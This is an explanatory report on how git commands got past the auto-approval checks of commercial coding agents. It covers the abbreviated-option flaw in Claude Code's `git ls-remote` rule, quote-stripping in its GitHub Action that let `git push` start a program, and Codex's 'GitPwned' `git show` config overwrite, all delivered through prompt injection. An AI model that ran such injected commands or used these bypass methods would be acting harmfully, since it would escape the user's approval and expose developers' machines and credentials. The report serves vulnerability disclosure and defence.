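# Reported Auto-Approval Bypasses Involving Git Commands in Commercial Coding Agents

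## How coding agents approve commands, and how git starts other programs

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on a developer's machine or a build server. Commercial examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, GitHub Copilot CLI and the code editor Cursor. These agents run the same commands a programmer would, such as running tests, searching for a word or using the version-control program git to list changes since yesterday. Before running many of these commands, the agent shows the user an approval prompt. It runs others without a prompt because a rule classifies them as safe, which is called auto-approval. Git commands that only display information are among the most commonly auto-approved. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed flaws in several agents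 that allowed such a git command to run an attacker's code.

The cases depend on two mechanisms: the procedure by which an agent approves a command, and the ways in which git starts helper programs.

### Why agents ask, and which commands they exempt

A command that an agent starts usually has the user's rights, so it can delete a folder, read a private key or upload a file. The model may pick a harmful command by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which the model treats text that a stranger put in a file, web page or issue as an instruction. For example, when a developer asks an agent to fix a bug reported on a public tracker, both the request and the report reach the model as text, and a paragraph in the report that addresses the agent may steer what it does next. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, names prompt injection as the way an attacker would exploit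 a gap in command approval.

Telling the model to be careful is not enough, so vendors put the check in ordinary program code. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the program rather than the model enforces the permission rules. Instructions in a prompt or project file affect what the model attempts, but they don't change what the program allows.

Asking every time has a drawback, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" over and over stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of prompts, so asking rarely changes what happens. That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic concedes, and an attentive reviewer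 would approve those too. Anthropic was also arguing for fewer prompts in that announcement.

Vendors have reduced permission prompts in several ways. One is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a command may read, write or reach. Sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to the company's *claude code sandboxing* (October 2025). Another way is auto mode, in which a second model, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

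The simplest way to approve commands is an allowlist, a list of commands that may run without an approval prompt. The vendor supplies part of the list, and the user can add to it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code uses static analysis, which inspects a command without running it, to let through safe commands such as `echo` and `cat`. In *The Agent Security Paradox*, written for the company Pillar Security, Lisichkin (2026) observes that developers routinely allowlist `git`, `python` and `npm` to reduce friction.

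Git's display commands are obvious candidates for automatic approval. An agent needs `git status` and `git diff` around almost every edit to see which files differ and how. It needs `git log` and `git show` to find out when a line changed and why, and `git branch` to see which line of development it is on. Asking the user to approve each command would constantly interrupt the work for no visible gain. The commands also sound harmless in Git's manual, where the one-line descriptions of `status`, `log`, `diff` and `show` all begin with "Show". Claude Code's built-in read-only set accordingly includes "read-only forms of git", alongside commands such as `ls`, `grep` and `head`.

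"Read-only" is still a loose description. `git status` can refresh git's index, its internal record of the project's files, as a side effect. More important for the cases that follow, a command described as "read-only" may start another program even if it changes no project files.

### From the model's proposal to the shell

Before running any command, a coding agent may ask once whether the user trusts the project folder, a check called workspace trust. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry compares Anthropic's version to the one in Microsoft's editor VS Code, where the developer acknowledges the risk before the tool gets broader access. In Claude Code, trust normally covers the whole git repository. It also activates the allow rules included in the project, which the project's author may have written. Rules that block a command or require the user's approval apply even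 without trust, because they can only restrict the agent. The trust dialog appears only in interactive sessions, not in scripted runs.

Suppose the developer has accepted and now asks why a test started failing last week. The steps below follow Claude Code's documentation. Other agents have broadly the same parts but different rules.

1. The model proposes a command, here `git log --stat`, which lists past commits and the files each one touched. At this point the command is only text.
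2. The command checker, the part of the agent that decides whether a command needs approval, takes the text apart. Claude Code splits a compound command at operators such as `&&` and the pipe, strips known wrappers such as `timeout`, and compares each piece with its rules. Rules that refuse come first, then rules that demand a question, then rules that allow, and the first match decides. A piece may also pass because it belongs to the built-in read-only set. A command that the checker can't fully parse, or one longer than 10,000 characters, goes to the user.
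3. The approval prompt shows the command and offers a yes or a no. Often it also offers a yes that saves a rule, and for shell commands that rule then holds for later sessions anywhere in the same repository.
4. The sandbox, if the user has enabled one, confines the command. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes limits on both files and network access.
5. The shell fills in variables and wildcards, finds the program and starts it. Git then reads its settings and does its work.

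In this sequence, `git log --stat` goes directly from step 2 to step 4 because allowlisted commands skip the approval prompt. They still pass through the command checker, which has to recognise them, and a working sandbox confines them like other commands. But users enable the sandbox separately. Without it, a command wrongly allowed in step 2 goes straight to the shell. The sandbox can also replace the prompt. Under Claude Code's default settings, enabling it lets many sandboxed commands run without approval, even where a general rule requires a prompt for every shell command.

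Step 2 is the weak point because the checker works mainly from the text of the command, while the outcome in step 5 also depends on what the shell does to that text and on what git finds in the folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push` does not match a push that has another option between `git` and `push`, and such a rule is not a security boundary around the program.

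Some of Claude Code's exceptions to auto-approval address this gap. In Manual mode, it prompts the user before running a git command with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could expand the wildcard into an option after the check. It also prompts before running a command that changes to a different folder and then runs git there, since git may execute that folder's hooks.

### How a display command starts another program

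The subcommand, the word after `git`, is not enough to classify a command. For example, `git branch` lists local branches and changes nothing, but `git branch notes` creates a branch called `notes`. The manual describes the subcommand as "List, create, or delete branches". In Claude Code's rule syntax, an allow rule for exactly `git branch` matches only the listing command, while `git branch *` also matches commands that create or delete branches.

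The example stays inside git. In other cases the extra words, or something outside the command altogether, cause git to start a different program.

Options are the most visible way to make git start another program, because they appear in the command text, where a checker can find them. In `git show --stat`, `show` is the subcommand and `--stat` is an option that only changes the display. Other options take the name of a program as their value. Git also has a general option, `-c`, which sets a configuration value for one run and overrides the configuration files, so it can change most of the settings described below. Anthropic warns that an allow rule with a wildcard between `git` and the subcommand also allows `-c`, "which makes git run a program you name".

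Environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it, are harder to see because an earlier command can set them without leaving a trace in a later command. The important one here names the pager, a program that shows long output one screen at a time. According to its manual, git checks the variable `GIT_PAGER`, then the setting `core.pager`, then the general variable `PAGER`, and then uses a default that is usually `less`. The shell interprets the value, so it can hold a whole command as well as a program's name. Another variable, `GIT_EXTERNAL_DIFF`, names a program that git runs to generate diffs instead of using its built-in code.

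Such a value does not always take effect. Git normally starts a pager, for example, only when its output goes to a terminal. When Nizry tried the pager setting on a `git log` that Claude Code ran by itself at startup, no pager started because Claude Code was collecting the output in memory. The pager would normally start if an agent ran the command in a real terminal.

The third route is repository configuration, the settings in a plain text file called `config` in a repository's `.git` directory. Most control routine behavior, such as how git treats line endings. A few name programs for git to start, such as the pager, the text editor for commit messages, and the program that connects to a remote server. Git reads the file when it runs in that repository, so exactly the same command can start different programs in two folders.

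One of these settings, `core.fsmonitor`, matters particularly for `git status`. In a project with many thousands of files, it lets git find out which ones changed without examining each file. If the value is "true", git uses its own monitor, available on Windows and macOS, and Git's manual says that commands such as `git status` start this monitor automatically when necessary. Otherwise git treats the value as the path of a helper program and runs it to get the list of changed files. Starting a second program is therefore documented behaviour for the command that most people would call the safest in git, and a developer with a very large project may well want it.

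A git hook is a script that git runs automatically at a set event. The pre-commit hook runs before git records a commit and can stop it, such as when a check fails. The post-checkout hook runs after a switch to another branch. Hooks sit in a folder inside `.git` unless a setting points elsewhere, and git ignores any that lack permission to execute. Most hook events are triggered by commands that change something, such as commit, merge or push, so a hook may not run during a long series of display commands and may run only when the work is done.

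### What a clone carries and what it leaves behind

Configuration and hooks can name programs, so it matters where those files come from. An ordinary `git clone` fetches the project's history and current files, but not the sender's `.git/config` or hooks. The recipient's own git creates the new configuration and takes hooks from templates on the recipient's machine. According to the notes to a change in Git's *clone* command, the standard templates contain only disabled examples, although an administrator can put live hooks there. On this basis, the manual describes it as generally safe to clone a repository with untrusted content and inspect it with `git log`.

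According to the manual's next paragraph, however, it is not safe to run git commands in a `.git` directory that itself comes from an untrusted source, because git executes the commands in its configuration and hooks as usual. A typical example is a zip archive, which can contain the whole project folder, including `.git`, so the sender's settings still work after someone unpacks it.

By default, git refuses to run in a repository that belongs to a different user of the machine. This check doesn't block a repository unpacked from an archive, because the files belong to the person who unpacked them. The manual advises cloning the unpacked repository first and working in the clone, but warns that this still carries some risk because part of git has to run on the untrusted directory to serve the copy.

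A 2017 message in the Git mailing list's *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks* thread describes a related problem with a repository on a network drive. Anyone who can write to its configuration or hooks can in effect run commands as the most privileged person who works in it. The ownership check now blocks some of these cases, but not those where the victim owns the repository and a less privileged colleague can write to it.

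The rule about clones covers only the `.git` directory. A clone still copies every ordinary file in the project, including files that configure the agent. Anthropic's documentation, for example, mentions checking Claude Code's permission settings into version control so that a team can share them. Workspace trust is the safeguard for those settings. A `.git` directory that is clean after cloning could also be changed later, for example by an agent that edits files.

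A bare repository is a git repository without working files, a form servers commonly use to store projects. Its configuration, hooks and history are directly in a folder of any name, rather than inside a `.git` directory. Git will not store a folder called `.git` as part of a project's contents, but the parts of a bare repository look like ordinary files, so somebody can commit them inside a larger project and a clone will include them. If a git command then runs within that folder, git can recognise it as a repository and use the configuration there.

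Git's manual describes this attack and a setting, `safe.bareRepository`, that makes git accept a bare repository only when the user names it explicitly. Git reads the setting only from places the repository can't alter, such as the user's global configuration. Users have to turn it on, and the manual suggests doing so for people who don't use bare repositories in their work.

### How to read an advisory and its score

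A security advisory is a vendor's notice about a flaw. It normally lists the affected versions, the first fixed version, the type of weakness and the possible damage. For flaws in coding agents, the most informative part is usually the preconditions. It matters a lot whether an attack requires the user to open a prepared folder and accept the trust prompt, or only requires the agent to read a web page while a certain command is on the allowlist.

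Most advisories carry a CVE, a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. One CVE can cover several bugs, so the number of CVEs is a poor count of bugs. RyotaK found eight ways to run commands in Claude Code without approval, and all eight share CVE-2025-66032. The year in a CVE can also differ from the year the flaw was reported. Lisichkin says that CVE-2026-22708, a flaw in Cursor, was reported in August 2025 and fixed in January 2026.

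The severity score from 0 to 10 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. In version 3.1 the scorer answers a fixed set of questions, and each answer has a numerical weight. If the damage stays within the component under attack, the calculation is:

- exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)], where C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability

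The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If there is no impact, the score is 0. A flaw that lets an attacker run any code does high harm on all three counts (0.56 each), so its impact is about 5.87. In this example, the attack is also not complex (0.77) and needs no prior privileges (0.85). The score then depends on the attack vector, which is weighted 0.55 if local and 0.85 if over the network, and on user interaction, which is weighted 0.62 if required and 0.85 if not.

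| Attack vector | User has to act | User does not have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Network | 8.8 | 9.8 |

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical, so these two answers alone can move a flaw from one class to the other.

For coding agents, both the attack vector and the need for user interaction are open to argument. CVSS guidance tends towards "local" when a program on the victim's machine processes a malicious file, however the file got there, and this fits a repository prepared by an attacker. A scorer thinking of an injected instruction on a web page may well choose "network". Opening a project folder or approving a harmless-looking git command might count as user interaction or as normal use of the product. If the command is on the allowlist, the user isn't asked to approve it at all.

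This is the main reason why one flaw may have two scores. The vendor often publishes the first and knows how people configure the product. The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, may add its own, and its analysts work from the public record. If an advisory is vague about preconditions, they have to assume a bad case. The two scorers may also use different versions of the scoring system. Version 4.0 distinguishes between a user who is only doing normal work and one who has to take a specific step, and it calculates scores differently from version 3.1. The same flaw can therefore get different scores under the two versions even when both scorers agree on the facts.

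## Claude Code: git options that the command checker misread

Security researchers found two cases in which Claude Code's command checker and git interpreted the same command text differently, in ways that let an attacker run code. In one, the checker looked for a dangerous option by its full name, but git also accepts shortened names. In the other, the checker removed quoted text before inspecting the command, but git still received that text.

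### Shortened option names and CVE-2025-66032

When RyotaK, a security engineer at GMO Flatt Security in Japan, examined Claude Code in 2025, it already ran a number of supposedly read-only commands without an approval prompt, including `man`, `sort` and `sed`. Several of these commands have a few options that write files or start programs. To block those options, Anthropic gave each command a regular expression, a pattern that defines which text matches. According to RyotaK, these expressions named an allowed command and then excluded certain options, so Claude Code in effect had an allowlist of commands with a denylist of options inside it.

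One of the allowed commands was `git ls-remote`, which lists the branches and tags in another repository without downloading project files. An agent might use it to check whether a release already has a tag. To produce the list, git starts a companion program on the machine that stores the other repository. One option of `git ls-remote` sets the path to that program, which helps when a server keeps it in an unusual folder. But git runs whatever program the option specifies, and if the other repository is a folder on the developer's machine, the program runs on that machine.

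Anthropic had anticipated this. Its expression let a command through only if three conditions held:

- The command began with `git ls-remote`.
- The full name of the dangerous option appeared nowhere after that.
- The rest of the text had none of the characters with which the shell joins or redirects commands, such as the pipe and the semicolon.

The second condition failed because git accepts shortened option names. For example, `git ls-remote --tags` lists only tags, and typing `--tag` or `--ta` gives the same list. If the typed letters match the start of only one option's name, git uses that option. If they match several, it stops with an error.

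Git accepts some shortened option names, so a checker that blocked `--tags` by searching for that string would miss `--tag`, and git would still list the tags. RyotaK shortened the option that names a program in the same way. Claude Code classified the command as read-only and ran it without an approval prompt, and git started the program RyotaK had chosen.

Adding the shortened names to the denylist would have closed this gap, but not reliably. The valid abbreviations depend on a subcommand's other options, so they can change with a new version of git. Anthropic would also have had to learn the equivalent parsing rules for every other program on the list.

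Claude Code allowed `git ls-remote` by default, so an attack didn't require the user to add a rule or approve anything. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory, reliable exploitation required the ability to put untrusted content into Claude Code's context window, the text that the model has before it as it works. That content could come from a file in the project or a web page. The model then had to propose the prepared command. RyotaK's demonstrations establish that Claude Code would run such a command without asking for approval, but not how often injected text would lead the model to propose it, which probably varies with the model.

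### The other seven routes

Git was the fourth of eight routes in RyotaK's post. The first three used `man`, `sort` and `history`, which each had a dangerous option that Anthropic's expression did not exclude, so a fuller denylist would have stopped them.

It would have helped less with the others. The text editor `sed` can run shell commands through its own editing language, without any special option. For `xargs`, which passes its input to another command, the checker and the program differed in which word they treated as an option's value and which as the command to run. The search tool `rg` received extra options through a shell variable that expands into a space, so the checker read one word where the program later received several. The eighth route was more general and used some Bash variable syntax that Claude Code didn't filter, so a command that looked like a simple `echo` could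 assemble and run a different one.

Anthropic's developers knew about the git option and excluded it, so this wasn't an oversight like the one in `man`. But their exclusion covered only one of the several spellings that git accepts.

### What the advisory covers

Anthropic published its advisory on 3 December 2025 and thanked RyotaK for reporting the flaw. Users with automatic updates had already received the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) lists every version before 1.0.93 as affected.

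The description in both places attributes the flaw to command-parsing errors involving `$IFS` (the shell variable from the `rg` route) and short command-line flags, and it doesn't mention git. The connection between this CVE and `git ls-remote` comes from RyotaK's January 2026 post.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw at 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and at 9.8 under version 3. The 9.8 fits a network attack that needs no action by the user, while the 8.7 probably assumes some user involvement. Three other Claude Code advisories from 2025 also have a score of 8.7, and all three classify the user's involvement as "passive", meaning the user is only doing normal work. If the same classification applies here, the scorers agree that the attack comes over the network but differ over whether a developer who is simply using the agent takes part in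 it.

### From a denylist to an allowlist

In response, Anthropic replaced the denylist with an allowlist in version 1.0.93. RyotaK recommends an allowlist for any feature that decides whether a command may run.

A denylist lets through any option it doesn't contain, whereas an allowlist sends the command to the user for approval. If the allowlist contains `--tags` and an agent writes `--tag`, the checker finds no match and Claude Code asks the developer. The question is unnecessary in this case, but answering it is a small inconvenience compared with letting an unfamiliar spelling start a program. Anthropic's own remarks on approval fatigue suggest that these interruptions add up, which gives vendors a continuing reason to lengthen the allowlist.

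GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* includes another flaw from 2025, in which Anthropic's default list of safe commands was too broad. An attacker could have Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without a permission prompt for either action. The commands were on the list, so the checker didn't need to misread anything.

Nor does an allowlist help if the checker divides the text into the wrong words before it consults the list. Three further advisories from the second half of 2025 concern this kind of error:

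- OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025), published in August in a database of flaws in open-source packages, describes a parsing error with `echo` that let an untrusted command run without confirmation (CVE-2025-54795). Anthropic has since deprecated the versions before 1.0.24.
- OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) followed in September, with the same consequence for `rg` (CVE-2025-58764).
- OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), from November, concerns `sed`. The error allowed writes to arbitrary files on the user's machine (CVE-2025-64755).

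All three commands also appear among RyotaK's eight routes, under a different CVE. One careless line of code is unlikely to explain that overlap. `sed` has a small programming language, and the shell syntax around `echo` can be complex, so a short formula is poorly suited to checking either. The advisory dates don't show the order in which Anthropic fixed the flaws, since at least the December advisory came out after its fix had reached users.

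Freitag, a developer who tested Claude Code's permissions, found no documentation listing the commands that ran without approval and worked out part of the list by trial, including `ls`, `pwd` and `diff`. In version 1.0.85, Freitag could get around a rule blocking a file by using `diff` to compare it with an empty one, which printed the blocked file's contents. By version 2.0.22, Claude Code asked for approval before running that comparison. Version 1.0.93 falls between those two versions, but the change may be unrelated to RyotaK's report.

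### Quoted text in Anthropic's GitHub Action

The second git case occurred on a build server, where nobody was present to answer an approval prompt. GitHub Actions is a service that runs scripted jobs on a temporary machine, called a runner, when something happens in a repository. Anthropic lets users run Claude Code this way, and did so itself in Claude Code's public repository. Anyone could open an issue there, and the agent would read it as part of its work.

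Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, tested that arrangement and presented the results at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. Meged also tested Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in those companies' own repositories. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged used the default configurations, so the vendors could not blame a customer's settings.

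Cyber Elite's *Claude Code และ Gemini CLI มีช่องโหว่ที่ทำให้ GitHub Issue สามารถเข้าถึงความลับของ CI Workflow ได้* (2026), a Thai security bulletin, explains that Claude Code's command checker was vulnerable because it removed everything inside single quotes before running its 23 checks.

There is a sound reason to do this. In Bash, single quotes turn off the special meaning of every character between them. Take a search for commits whose message mentions either of two words:

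`git log -E --grep='login|logout'`

The vertical bar would normally send the output of one command into another, but inside the quotes it is only part of the search text. A checker that treats every vertical bar as a sign of a second command would raise a false alarm here. Removing the quoted part first avoids this, because it leaves `git log -E --grep=`, which contains no shell operators.

Removing the quoted text therefore works for checking what the shell will do, but it doesn't show what git will do. The shell strips off the quotation marks and passes the full value, `login|logout`, to git, which uses it as the option requires. With `--grep`, git searches for it. But `git push`, which sends commits to another repository, has an option whose value is the name of a program to run. When that value was in single quotes, the checker saw an option with no value, although git still received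 the name of a program to start. Adversa AI likewise describes the flag as "read as empty and then executed".

The `git push` error is closely related to the one in `git ls-remote`, although `git push` isn't a read-only command. Both options exist because git needs a companion program at the other end of a connection, and in both cases the checker approved the command and git then received the name of that program. The checker had the full text of the `git ls-remote` command but searched for the wrong spelling. It had already discarded the relevant part of the `git push` command, so a longer list of forbidden options would have made no difference unless Anthropic had also forbidden this option with an empty value.

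The attacker only needed to write an issue that the agent would read and act on. On a developer's machine, somebody might notice a suspicious command on the screen even after the checker passed it, but nobody was watching the runner.

### What the build server exposed

The flaw let Meged execute code on the runner, which gave access to the job's credentials. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that an attacker could read arbitrary files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. The attacker could then use Anthropic's models on the key owner's account and act in the repository within the limits the job sets for the GitHub token.

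The token is the more worrying of the two. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* mentions changes to the repository as a possible consequence, and if many people install from that repository, a change could spread to all of them. Meged demonstrated the theft of credentials but not an altered release of Claude Code, which would also have depended on the token's rights and on any reviews between a commit and a release.

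Meged described the chain in an interview for Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). In Meged's view, prompt injection was only the means of delivery, and the flaws were in the program around the model. One part of that program approves a command because it looks safe, and another publishes the output by default. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but together they reveal a secret to a stranger.

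### How Anthropic patched it

According to Witts, Anthropic's first fix was to remove the agent's access to Bash, the shell it had used to run git, so the agent could no longer run `git push`, however the attacker quoted the command.

Meged then looked for ways to get the secrets out without running code and found two, neither of which involved git. The first used read commands that Claude Code approved automatically. The second used public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent's requests to a repository there changed numbers that anyone could look up. Anthropic patched each of Meged's findings and paid a bounty each time.

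Secondary accounts have conflated these findings. Underhill's table has a single row for Claude Code, which lists remote code execution and credential theft as the risk and CVE-2026-54316 as part of the response. That CVE belongs to a later finding in the series, though a reader of the table would naturally assign it to the git flaw. Cyber Elite states that the `git push` flaw has no CVE and that no official source names a fixed version. Adversa AI places the code execution "after three rounds of patch and bypass", whereas in Witts's chronology it came first and the other two followed.

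Witts also reports that the vendors have patched all of the vulnerabilities. The missing version number is consistent with this, because a vendor can remove a job's shell access by changing its configuration, without releasing a new version of the agent. However, administrators have less information than in RyotaK's case. Claude Code 1.0.93 and later include the `git ls-remote` fix, but there is no version number to check for the `git push` flaw, and a scanner that looks for known CVEs will not report it.

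Meged says that in each of the three rounds, the patch closed the hole, but Meged could see from it where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and therefore where to look next. Meged argues that paying for one bypass at a time lets a vendor treat each as closed while the underlying exposure remains, but adds that the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy.

The findings partly support this. The later attacks succeeded against a configuration that Anthropic had just tightened. But removing the shell fixed more than one option, and it limited the attacker to leaking data through a side channel, which is considerably less powerful than running arbitrary code. Novee also has a commercial interest in the idea that such flaws keep coming back, because it builds AI agents for penetration testing.

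Meged proposes checking a value again when a component uses it, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only". For the quoting flaw, that would mean examining the command as git receives it, after the shell has removed the quotation marks. The program's name would then have been available to the checker, but the checker would still have needed information that this `git push` option starts a program. An allowlist of options is meant to supply that kind of information.

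### Which git commands run without approval now

Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026 is more explicit than what was available to Freitag. Anthropic still doesn't list which forms of git belong to Claude Code's built-in read-only set, though the security documentation gives `git status` as an example. Users can't edit the set, but they can add a rule that blocks a particular command or makes Claude Code always ask before running it.

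These read-only commands run without a permission prompt in every mode. Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode, where even these commands may have to wait for the classifier. In Manual mode, where the user answers permission prompts, the rules for git are as follows.

| Command in Manual mode | Does Claude Code ask? |
|---|---|
| A read-only form of git, such as `git status` | No |
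| `git push`, with no rule that allows it | Yes |
| `git status` joined to `npm test` | Yes, because of `npm test` |
| Git with an unquoted wildcard | Yes |
| A change to a different folder, followed by git | Yes |
| A "change" to the folder the agent is already in, followed by git | No |
| A command that also sets `PATH` or `IFS` | Yes |
| A command that the checker can't fully parse | Yes |

If the user approves the third command for good, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, since `git status` never needed one.

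Several of these rules relate to the earlier flaws. The wildcard rule applies to commands with options for writing files or running programs, and Anthropic includes git in that group along with `find`, `sort` and `sed`. The company therefore treats only some forms of git as safe, which is more cautious than the term "read-only" suggests. RyotaK's attack on `rg` also used `IFS`, but it read the variable, while the current rule covers commands that change it. The last row reverses the old default for text that the checker doesn't understand. Even a user's rule allowing all git commands doesn't suppress that approval prompt, though a command in the sandbox can run without it.

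A user-written rule can be much broader than the built-in set, which covers read-only forms. For example, `git log *` matches every `git log` command, whatever its options. Anthropic warns that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to limit the download tool `curl` to GitHub addresses, which fails to match if an option comes before the address or if the address is held in a variable. Anthropic's own expression for `git ls-remote` had the same weakness.

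Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is written. A user who wants to keep the prompts but doesn't trust the built-in checker can also add a script that inspects the full text of each command before it runs. All of this applies to commands that the model proposes, not to the git commands that Claude Code runs for itself at startup.

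## Codex CLI: a git display command that could write files

In early 2026, OpenAI's Codex CLI approved five git subcommands by name (`branch`, `status`, `log`, `diff` and `show`) without checking their options. Claude Code's checker did look for dangerous git options but missed one spelling. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) describes how an attacker could use `git show` to change a repository's configuration so that a later `git diff` started a program of the attacker's choice. Pillar Security published the finding as "GitPwned" on 20 July 2026, more than five months after OpenAI had fixed it.

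### What the allowlist switched off

Codex CLI has two layers of protection, a sandbox and a policy on when to ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox lets commands write only in the project folder and temporary folders, and gives them no network access. Codex asks before it goes beyond those limits.

Codex's allowlist of safe commands was on by default. If the word after `git` was one of the five allowlisted subcommands, Codex ran the command without an approval prompt and outside the sandbox, with all of the user's permissions. In Claude Code, an allowlisted command skips only the prompt.

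Codex probably didn't need to exempt safe-listed commands from its sandbox. In a 2025 fork of its code on docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust software, a single rule let commands run without a sandbox if they were on the safe list or the user had approved them for the session. In a comment beside the rule, a developer noted that users may approve a command because it has to run outside the sandbox, but a known-safe command would probably be fine inside it.

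According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, the sandbox keeps a project's `.git` directory read-only even when Codex can write to the rest of the project. If that protection already applied in January, then without the exemption the sandbox would have stopped the attack at its first step.

Codex's other checks did not catch the command. Its separate list of dangerous commands included only two git subcommands, `git reset` and `git rm`. Its check for shell operators missed the command because git writes the file itself, without shell redirection.

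### Two ordinary commands

`git show` normally prints a commit on the screen, but one of its options sends the output to a file instead. Git also lets the caller choose the wording and layout of the output. Whoever writes the command can therefore decide both which file git writes and what goes into it.

That file can be the repository configuration, which has a setting for the external program that `git diff` uses to compare files. Once the attacker has used `git show` to write this setting, the next `git diff` in the repository runs the program it specifies.

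Neither command looks dangerous alone. `git show` starts no other program and only writes text to a file inside the project, which coding agents do routinely. `git diff` needs no unusual option, and a careful developer would run it to review the agent's work. A checker that examines one command at a time can catch the attack only at `git show`, where the option and file name are visible. By the time someone runs `git diff`, the dangerous part is in a file that the checker doesn't read.

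The delay also means that something other than Codex may trigger the attack. Codex could run `git diff` without asking, since that command was on the list too, but the developer might equally run it in an ordinary terminal, where Codex's sandbox has no effect.

The attack leaves a trace because Git replaces the whole configuration file, so the repository loses its other settings, such as the address of the server it normally pushes to. A developer might notice when a push fails, but people usually look at a diff before they push.

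In Pillar's demonstration, a user asks Codex to help write a changelog and points it to external documentation that contains the injected instruction. Codex asks for approval before running the download tool `curl`, which wasn't on the list, but runs the prepared `git show` command without asking. The researchers' program opened the macOS calculator, a common harmless way to prove that code ran. A real attacker would have needed to get the model to read and act on the injected text, then wait for somebody to run `git diff`.

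### The argument over model refusal

Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026 through Bugcrowd, a company that handled vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd's staff couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. They asked for clarification the next day, and Pillar sent a video in which the attack worked.

Fogel argues that the model's refusal didn't show Codex was safe, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. It might refuse the same prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, so security reviewers have to consider what happens when it complies. In Codex, no other safeguard would have stopped the command.

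The nine refusals are an illustration, as Fogel gives no measured rate, but arithmetic supports the point. If a model complies with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in ten, that chance is about 65% after 10 attempts and 90% after 22. Even when *p* is one in a thousand, an instruction that reaches the agents of 1,000 developers has a 63% chance of working on at least one.

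Refusal still cuts the risk of a single encounter a hundredfold if the chance of success falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, which matters to a developer whose agent reads the malicious page only once. Treating each reading as independent also favours Pillar's argument, since a model that reliably recognises a particular injected text may refuse it every time, and a thousand readings would then add little risk.

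But an attacker can install Codex, try many wordings in private and publish only one that works. The refusal rate for one wording is weak evidence of the rate for another, and it may change when the user switches models. The request can also look harmless, because users have good reasons to ask an agent to save git's output in a file. OpenAI warns in its documentation that prompt injection can cause Codex to follow untrusted instructions.

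Pillar is therefore right that a refusal doesn't show the command checker to be sound. The refusal rate still affects how urgent a flaw is, and vendors do take difficulty into account. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Google downgraded two of Pillar's findings in its coding agent, Antigravity, because it considered them difficult to exploit. Pillar also sells a product that monitors what agents do on developers' machines, so it has a commercial interest in the view that the model's judgement isn't enough.

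OpenAI confirmed a severity score of 8.6 for GitPwned on 29 January. *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, gives the same score under CVSS version 3, for a local attack of low complexity that requires user interaction. It also classifies the damage as spreading beyond the vulnerable component. An otherwise identical flaw whose damage stayed inside the component would score 7.8. Rating GitPwned's attack complexity as high because the model often refuses would lower its score modestly, from 8.6 to 7.7, which still counts as high severity. Mend.io's score under version 4.0 is 9.3.

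Bugcrowd could have tested the checker separately from the model. The tests that OpenAI later added to Codex do this by passing commands straight to the checker. These tests give the same result every time, so they can show whether a particular gap is closed, whereas tests of a model's refusals can only estimate how often it refuses.

### A patch without a CVE

Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI on 15 January. A week later OpenAI rated it P2, the second-highest priority on Bugcrowd's five-level scale, and said a fix was in progress. Version 0.95.0 came out on 4 February, four weeks after the report, and Pillar received a bounty on 17 February.

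The flaw had no CVE when Pillar published it. Cohen and colleagues listed it as "awaiting CVE" on 20 July, and Mend.io also reported that none had been assigned in an entry updated the following day. Fogel's summary gives GitPwned the identifier GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw, but the timeline in the same post uses it for an earlier Codex flaw with the same score. That flaw let the model supply the working directory that determined where commands could write. Anyone who looks up the identifier will probably find the earlier flaw instead of GitPwned.

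OpenAI's release notes for 0.95.0 listed the change among the bug fixes, in one line about hardening "Git command safety", and didn't mention a vulnerability. Rapoport (2026), in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, notes that Codex CLI doesn't update itself. An old copy on a build server can therefore keep the flaw indefinitely.

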